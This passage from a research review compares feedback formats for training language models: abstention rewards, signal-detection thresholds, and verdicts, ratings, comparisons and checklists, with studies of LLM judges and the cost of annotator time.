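| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 91% | 53% | 1.25 | −0.69 |
| +1, −1, +40 | never | 68% | 22% | 1.22 | +0.15 |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 changed almost nothing. Offering 40 points for abstaining, far more than any answer could earn, cut the share of its wrong answers that the model gave from 52 to 22 percent. The model still gave about two thirds of its right answers, although it would have scored more by always abstaining. The stated payoffs moved the model's threshold for answering but left its sensitivity about the same, with d′ between 1.2 and 1.3 throughout.

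The reward for abstaining may therefore explain why Kalai and colleagues saw a response and Wang and colleagues did not. But Kalai and colleagues also ran a small test with penalties and got similar results, so differences in the models or questions may also matter.

Zong and colleagues' full method adds five written principles, including one to make no assumptions without evidence. With these, GPT-5 mini's J rose from 0.38 to 0.44, which they interpret as better-targeted abstention. However, its d′ stayed at 1.22, and J rose because c moved from −0.66 to −0.26, closer to the neutral point where J is greatest. Llama 3 8B's results support their interpretation better. Its d′ was 1.34 with the full method, compared with 0.70 when the researchers withheld the same number of answers by choosing those with the lowest stated confidence.

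### Moving a model's threshold or its sensitivity

Training can also move a model's threshold without making it better at telling the cases apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FlipAct that measures the two separately. The model judges whether using a particular tool is wise in a particular situation. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously damp one. A fixed rule scores, from −3 to +3, how much closer to normal the tool brings the room, and the right answer is yes if the score is above zero.

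For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of yes answers at each score. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's threshold for acting. A reluctant model has a positive threshold.

Of the 21 models whose threshold could be measured well, 18 were reluctant to act. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but size did not determine the threshold. Two 24-billion-parameter versions of Mistral-Small had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

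Dong and colleagues then tried to change both quantities. They "steered" models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity that made them more ready to say yes. They then trained the unsteered models to imitate their steered copies and, separately, trained them on the correct answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on new questions.

| | Sensitivity (slope) | Threshold | Accuracy |
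|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.75 | +1.88 | 65% |
| Imitating its steered copy | 0.73 | +0.86 | 70% |
| Training on correct answers | 1.22 | +0.18 | 83% |

Three other models showed the same pattern. Imitation moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity, while correct answers improved sensitivity and also brought the threshold close to zero. The threshold shift carried over to all six other benchmarks tested, but the gain in sensitivity did not. The shift raised accuracy where a model had been too reluctant and usually lowered it where the model was already too eager. Some of the shift was a preference for the word "yes", although models also became more likely to act on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers.

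FlipAct doesn't test payoffs or "I don't know" answers, but it raises the question of whether abstention training improves a model's recognition of what it knows or only raises its threshold for answering. Wei and colleagues credit TruthRL's results to better recognition. Totals of right, wrong and withheld answers can't show this, because a higher threshold alone would also reduce wrong answers. Making the trained model guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, would allow a comparison of d′ before and after training.

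### The case for plain marking

Plain right-or-wrong marking produced the most right answers in all four tests of factual knowledge that Gao and colleagues report for Llama. With plain marking, the model answered 66 percent of biomedical questions correctly, compared with 58 percent with KARL and 39 percent with fixed three-level rewards. Under plain marking, a group of answers with none right has no effect, so training concentrates on making right answers more likely. This is why Gao and colleagues use it in their first stage.

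Plain marking also suits work that someone can check easily. If testing a proposed bug fix takes 1 percent of the time a working fix would save, a proposal is worth making whenever it has more than a 1 percent chance of working. A coding model with a threshold of 50 percent would withhold many useful suggestions. Other mistakes do much more harm than a failed bug fix. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. Any single penalty will be wrong for some users, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want the model to be.

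A developer could therefore train for accuracy with plain marking and choose a threshold later, once the model's use is clear. Wang and colleagues support this approach with the gains they got by applying the penalty rule to stated confidence, but it requires a model whose confidence is still informative after training. In a chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

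Wei and colleagues found a similar loss with right-or-wrong marking itself. They had Llama answer each question many times and took the most common response. Before training, taking more samples led to more right answers, more abstentions and fewer wrong answers. After training with right-or-wrong marking, the model almost never abstained, however many samples they took.

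## Verdicts, ratings and comparisons tested against each other

In the calculations near the start, ratings and comparisons carried more information than approve-or-reject verdicts about answers far from the threshold. Those calculations assumed that a person's judgments are equally noisy in every format. Experiments that collect judgments of the same outputs in several formats can test that assumption, and some also measure how long each format takes.

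### Verdicts against comparisons

A user's reaction to a single message may be due to the answer, the question or something earlier in the conversation. A reward model has to separate these influences without a judgment of a second answer to the same prompt. When someone compares two answers to one prompt, the question and the earlier conversation are the same for both, so only the answers differ.

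Han and colleagues tested how much this matters before they trained a chatbot on hearts. They took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic and trained three reward models:

- on pairs of answers, with the usual Bradley–Terry method
- on the same pairs, but predicting "good" or "bad" for each answer separately
- on single answers, keeping one at random from each pair and labelling it good if people had preferred it and bad if they hadn't.

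The reward models then had to pick the preferred answer in new pairs. The one trained on single answers was about 3 percent less accurate than the one trained the usual way. The gap narrowed as the training data grew and was marginal above 100,000 samples.

These labels came from split comparisons, like those in the main KTO experiments, so the result has the same weakness. Every prompt was equally likely to come with a good or bad label, so learning which prompts please people didn't help the reward model. With real reactions, learning this could help. If users approve 95 percent of answers to joke requests and 60 percent of answers to tax questions, a reward model can predict most verdicts from the topic alone, without learning what makes a good answer about tax.

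Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to real verdicts in *RLBFF*. They counted an answer as good if all three of its annotators had called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and as bad if all three had called it slightly helpful or not helpful. They trained one reward model on these verdicts and another on comparisons of answers to the same prompts. On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better response, the model trained on verdicts scored 79.9 percent and the one trained on comparisons scored 78.5 percent. On a second test, JudgeBench, the scores were 71.4 and 68.9 percent.

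So verdicts did at least as well as comparisons here. But requiring three annotators to agree removes the contested answers, where differences in strictness matter most. A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would include those answers.

### Ratings against comparisons

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of ratings, found that they often disagree with comparisons of the same answers. People rated chatbot answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and other people compared the answers in pairs. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which answer in each pair was rated higher. They did this for 500 pairs with human evaluators and about 42,000 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator.

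The two formats gave different results for about 59 percent of the human pairs and 58 percent of the GPT-3.5 pairs. Most of these differences involved ties.

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27% | 14% |
| Tie in both formats | 13% | 28% |
| Winner in one format, tie in the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

When neither people's ratings nor their comparisons produced a tie, the two agreed on the winner 66 percent of the time. That is still low, since coin flips would agree half of the time.

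Some of the disagreement is ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within one format by checking a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of three others. Counting half a point when only one side called a tie, they found 62.7 percent agreement. With the same scoring, agreement between ratings and comparisons works out to 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1 percent. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The format may still have an effect, because two majorities should agree more often than a majority and one individual.

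Position was a bigger problem for GPT-3.5. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed, which happened for 47 percent of pairs. The newer GPT-4 did only slightly better in a small test, where the two formats disagreed on half of the pairs.

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings for 500 pairs of answers, both side by side and separately, and the results differed for 58 percent of the pairs. They suggest that evaluators pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. In one example, people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the dense answer alone marked it down for its density.

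### Several thresholds that can drift

A seven-point scale has six thresholds, and an evaluator can be stricter at some than at others. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people and GPT-3.5 both rated roughly 80 percent of answers above 4, so they were about equally strict at that threshold. But people gave a large share of answers a 7, while GPT-3.5 gave a 7 to fewer than 5 percent. An average rating would mix this difference in strictness with any difference in what the two noticed.

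Comparing two answers removes the effect of any strictness that applies equally to both. Having one person rate both answers in one sitting can do much the same. Suppose the noise in people's impressions has standard deviation σ, and their thresholds vary from person to person with standard deviation w. If different people rate the two answers, the difference between the ratings has a variance of about 2(σ² + w²), ignoring rounding. If one person rates both, their threshold cancels out and the variance is 2σ², the same as for a comparison. When w equals σ, having one person rate both answers halves the number of ratings needed for the same precision.

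Ratings can also be reused. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, had a teacher score a simulated robot's attempts from 0 to 10, and their algorithm compared each new score with all the earlier ones. A hundred scores give 4,950 pairs, while a hundred direct comparisons give 100. The 4,950 pairs come from only 100 noisy scores, so they carry much less information than 4,950 separate comparisons would. The robots still learned near-optimal behaviour with less feedback than a comparison-based method needed.

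In most of these tests, a script calculated the scores from the robot's true reward, so its standards never drifted. For human teachers, the researchers built a screen that shows similar earlier attempts beside the new one and lets the teacher correct old scores. The algorithm also treats small gaps between scores with a little more caution, taking a one-point gap as 94 percent certain and an eight-point gap as 99.5 percent certain.

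### A fixed opponent works like a threshold

A comparison has a winner even if neither answer is acceptable, so it doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to use. Someone who has just read both answers could add that verdict in a few more seconds.

Developers often report a win rate against one fixed opponent, which reintroduces a threshold. Using the earlier formula for comparisons, a model whose answers have quality q beats an opponent of quality q₀ with probability

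Φ((q − q₀)/(√2 × σ)).

The win rate against an opponent follows the approval curve, with the opponent's quality in place of the threshold c and somewhat more noise. A weak opponent acts like a lenient threshold, so win rates against it flatten out as models improve.

That happened to Arena Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The best models won more than 90 percent of the time on the original version, so version 2 has new prompts and a stronger opponent, OpenAI's o3-mini. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with version 2, further training raised Qwen3-32B's win rate from 44.0 to 55.6 percent. If the formula holds, this is an improvement of 0.41 noise units. Against an opponent two noise units weaker, the same improvement would have raised the win rate only from about 90 to 94 percent.

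The format of a test can also change which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote 64 answers to each of 553 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those from an older OpenAI model.

| How the picks were chosen | Win rate when people compared | Change when people compared | Change when people rated |
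|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% | | |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 39.2% | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% | +11.2 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each test favours the format used in training. The table supports this for comparisons, but the 0.7-point difference in the last column is small enough to be due to chance.

The two reward models also had unequal budgets, with $600 spent on comparisons and $150 on ratings. Five answers to a prompt need five ratings but form ten pairs, and GPT-3.5 had to process each pair twice. The study therefore doesn't show which format gives a developer more for the money.

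### Ties and "slightly better"

In Bansal and colleagues' data, 31 percent of human comparisons ended in a tie. A standard reward model could not use these ties because it learns only from winners and losers. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues keep ties by counting them as 0.5, and they use other values between 0 and 1 for finer scales. The reward model learns to predict these numbers.

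The 2024 paper proved that finer labels help if they are right on average, and tested them on two small language models. The table shows how often the resulting reward models picked the better answer on RewardBench, a set of comparisons unlike the training data.

| Labels used in training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
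| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability that A is better | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option brought most of the gain, and going from three levels to five added less than a point. On data similar to the training set, even exact probabilities improved accuracy by at most about half a point.

None of these labels came from people. The researchers used a large reward model to estimate the probability that A was better, then drew labels at random so that their average matched that probability. The labels therefore met the paper's main assumption by design. Xu and colleagues, who recommend simple win-or-lose labels, disagree with the paper about whether people's labels would meet it.

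The benefit of ties also depends on how many there are. In a second experiment with 32,768 comparisons, making a quarter of them ties raised Gemma's score on RewardBench from 83.2 to 84.9 percent and barely changed Llama's. When half were ties, both models scored slightly lower than with none. When all were ties, accuracy fell to chance or below, since a reward model can fit such data by giving every answer the same score.

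Liu and colleagues also propose clearer instructions for annotators, in which "slightly better" would mean that 75 percent of people prefer the answer. This would give everyone the same stated threshold, but annotators would have to guess what other people think, and the paper doesn't test whether they can do this accurately.

### Six kinds of feedback

Evaluators can also show a model what to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including robot walking and highway driving.

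| Feedback | What the evaluator supplies |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short clip of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | An example of expert behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a clip |
| Description | A value for a whole group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

For each kind of feedback, the researchers generated 10,000 pieces from the environment's true reward, trained a reward model on them and then used that model to train an agent. They repeated this with five sets of feedback.

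Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in every environment. When the researchers added errors, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Moderate error sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections.

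A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well the agent would do. In one walking task, agents came close to expert level with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward. This is a reason for caution about the experiments by Han and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, which measured only reward models.

The researchers combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the reward models' predictions, in one version giving less weight to uncertain ones. The combination did as well as the best single kind in one environment, but no better than the six did on average in another. Early tests suggested that a well-chosen subset works better than all six together.

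The simulation gave ratings and comparisons some unrealistic advantages. It assigned ratings using evenly spaced thresholds on the true reward, but a human evaluator would struggle to keep those thresholds steady. It also left out comparisons between clips of nearly equal quality. It gave descriptions an even larger advantage by counting a value for a whole group of situations as one piece of feedback, the same as a single rating. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

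### Checklists of yes-or-no questions

A checklist replaces the single verdict with several specific yes-or-no questions. For a corrected computer program, one question might be whether it fixes the error and another whether it includes comments. An evaluator can then fault the program for missing comments and still record that it works, which a single rejection would hide.

Wang and colleagues built such questions from people's written reviews. They chose yes-or-no answers over a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. They add that the problem gets worse for narrow qualities, since it's harder to tell "very concise" from "concise" than "concise" from "not concise".

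They started with reviews of two answers to each of about 41,000 prompts, with up to three reviewers per answer. A language model listed the qualities each review mentioned, marked whether the answer had them, and quoted the supporting words. They dropped qualities that an answer only partly had, 14 percent of the total. They then kept a quality only if the other reviewers of the same answer had mentioned something very similar. This cut 1.2 million items to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the reviewers' versions. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126 and agreed with the extracted item in 89 percent of cases.

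A reward model trained on these items scored 83.6 percent on RM-Bench and 76.3 percent on JudgeBench, well above the models trained on comparisons or on verdicts about overall helpfulness. Its advantage over the model trained on comparisons was largest on RM-Bench's hard questions (80.5 against 64.2 percent). On the easy questions, the model trained on comparisons did better (89.2 against 85.5 percent).

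Some of the gain came from extra information, because the researchers told the reward model during the test which quality to check in each category of question. When they always asked about the accuracy of information instead, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. Both are still above the scores for comparisons, but the second is only two points higher on a test with a few hundred questions, so that difference could be chance.

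Wang and colleagues also used the items to train a policy, which raised its Arena Hard score from 44.0 to 55.6 percent. Training with the comparison-based reward model reached only 47.5 percent. But the item-based reward model reasoned step by step before giving a verdict and the comparison-based one did not, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

The data also took a lot of time to produce. Each review was a paragraph of 50 to 250 words, and the filter discarded more than 90% of the extracted items. The reviewers could have made many more plain comparisons in the same time.

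### Where to set the pass mark

A developer can turn a checklist back into a single verdict by setting a pass mark. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how often such verdicts are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten facts. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every fact.

On the 180 answers with usable output, the evaluator marked 10.4 percent of the missing facts as present and overlooked only 0.1 percent of the facts that were present. With a pass mark of four facts, 96.1 percent of the resulting pass-or-fail verdicts were right. This fell to 92.8 percent at five and 90.0 percent at six, then rose to 91.7 percent at seven. The average answer contained about 5.5 facts, so with a pass mark near that average, one mistake could change the verdict on more answers.

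One answer explained how a refrigerator works and contained five of the ten facts. The evaluator also credited it with a sixth, about an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned. With a pass mark of six, the answer would have passed because of that one mistake.

The table shows how common this would be if the evaluator's mistakes were independent.

| Facts in the answer | Passes at a mark of six | Average number credited |
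|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 42% | 5.5 |
| 6 | over 99% | 6.4 |
| 7 | nearly 100% | 7.3 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 10.0 |

The pass mark is fixed, but the evaluator's leniency effectively lowers it. Raising the mark to seven would let through only 9 percent of answers with five facts, but would also reject 64 percent of those with six.

Using the number of credited facts as the reward avoids much of this. The average reward rises by about 0.9 for each fact the answer really contains, anywhere on the scale, so an answer with ten facts earns clearly more than one with seven. It also removes the incentive to gamble. Suppose a policy can write either an answer that always contains five facts or one that is equally likely to contain three or seven. Under this reward, both earn 5.5 on average. With a pass mark of six, the gamble passes 51 percent of the time and the safe answer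 42 percent. With a pass mark of four, the safe answer nearly always passes and the gamble passes only 77 percent of the time.

Counting items assumes they all matter equally. An answer about medicines that gave nine correct facts and recommended a fatal dose would score nine out of ten, so failing some items must be enough to reject the whole answer.

Checklists also show where an evaluator goes wrong. The 180 scored answers covered 13 questions, whose checklists had 130 facts in total. Five of those facts accounted for 25 of the evaluator's 85 mistakes, so a developer could rewrite those five. A log of overall verdicts would show only that the evaluator was somewhat lenient.

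### Time and agreement

Many researchers expect comparisons to be faster and more consistent than ratings, but recent measurements support this only for some tasks. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds per judgment, and comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons took 7.5 to 13.9 seconds, substantially less than ratings, but the test had only about five raters, and agreement among them varied widely. The caption study suggests that comparisons save more time when a task needs more thought.

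In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge translations in three formats. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or just said which of two was better and whether it was much better. The same three people judged each translation in every format. The table shows how much they agreed on which translation was better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

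| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Asking people only to choose the better translation hardly improved agreement, though it cut the cost by about a third. One would expect this if comparisons mainly cancel differences in judges' strictness, because having the same people judge every version had already removed much of the effect of those differences.

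Seeing two translations side by side helped translators mark errors more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way about 27 percent of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 67 percent of the time if they saw them together. They also became more consistent across translations they had not seen together, perhaps because the side-by-side work gave them a clearer idea of what counts as an error.

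The largest time difference between checklist scoring and comparison comes from legal work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 checklist scores and 1,530 comparisons from practising lawyers on 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments or revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents for each task, following prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document with a checklist, but only 1.92 minutes to compare two.

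Comparisons were also more accurate. They favoured the document that was meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for the checklist scores. AI evaluators showed the same pattern.

This seems to contradict the success of checklists in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but the checklists were very different. Legal experts wrote Yang and colleagues' checklists in advance, while the items in Wang and colleagues' checklists came from what reviewers had noticed in the particular answer. A list of required points would miss the difference between two legal documents if the weaker one included those points but argued them badly. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these checklists and to this way of creating good and bad documents.

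### Nine and a half minutes of a lawyer's time

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two legal documents is better and can pay for about nine and a half minutes of lawyers' time. That is enough time to score each document once against a checklist, or to have five lawyers each compare the two documents and go with the majority.

| Use of the time | Chance of choosing the better document |
|---|---|
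| One checklist score for each document | 54% |
| Five comparisons, if mistakes are independent | 79% |
| Five comparisons, if lawyers tend to make the same mistakes | 72% |

The last row is more realistic. If every lawyer had a 66.9 percent chance of being right on every pair, two lawyers would agree 56 percent of the time. In Yang and colleagues' data, two lawyers agreed 66.2 percent of the time. Some pairs must therefore be easier than others, or lawyers must share some preferences that differ from the intended order. The 72 percent assumes that the chance of being right varies between pairs just enough to produce the observed agreement.

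As the number of documents grows, scoring each one with a checklist becomes faster relative to comparing every pair, because each score can be reused. Scoring ten documents takes about 47 minutes, while comparing all 45 pairs takes about 86. But reusing scores doesn't make them more accurate, and a developer ranking ten documents can usually skip many of the pairs.

Yang and colleagues didn't collect simple verdicts, but the earlier calculations show how fast a verdict would have to be to match the efficiency of a comparison. If both documents are close to the threshold and the noise is the same in every format, two verdicts are worth one comparison, so a verdict can take up to 58 seconds. If both are two noise units above the threshold, it can take no more than 12 seconds, which isn't enough time to read a legal document.
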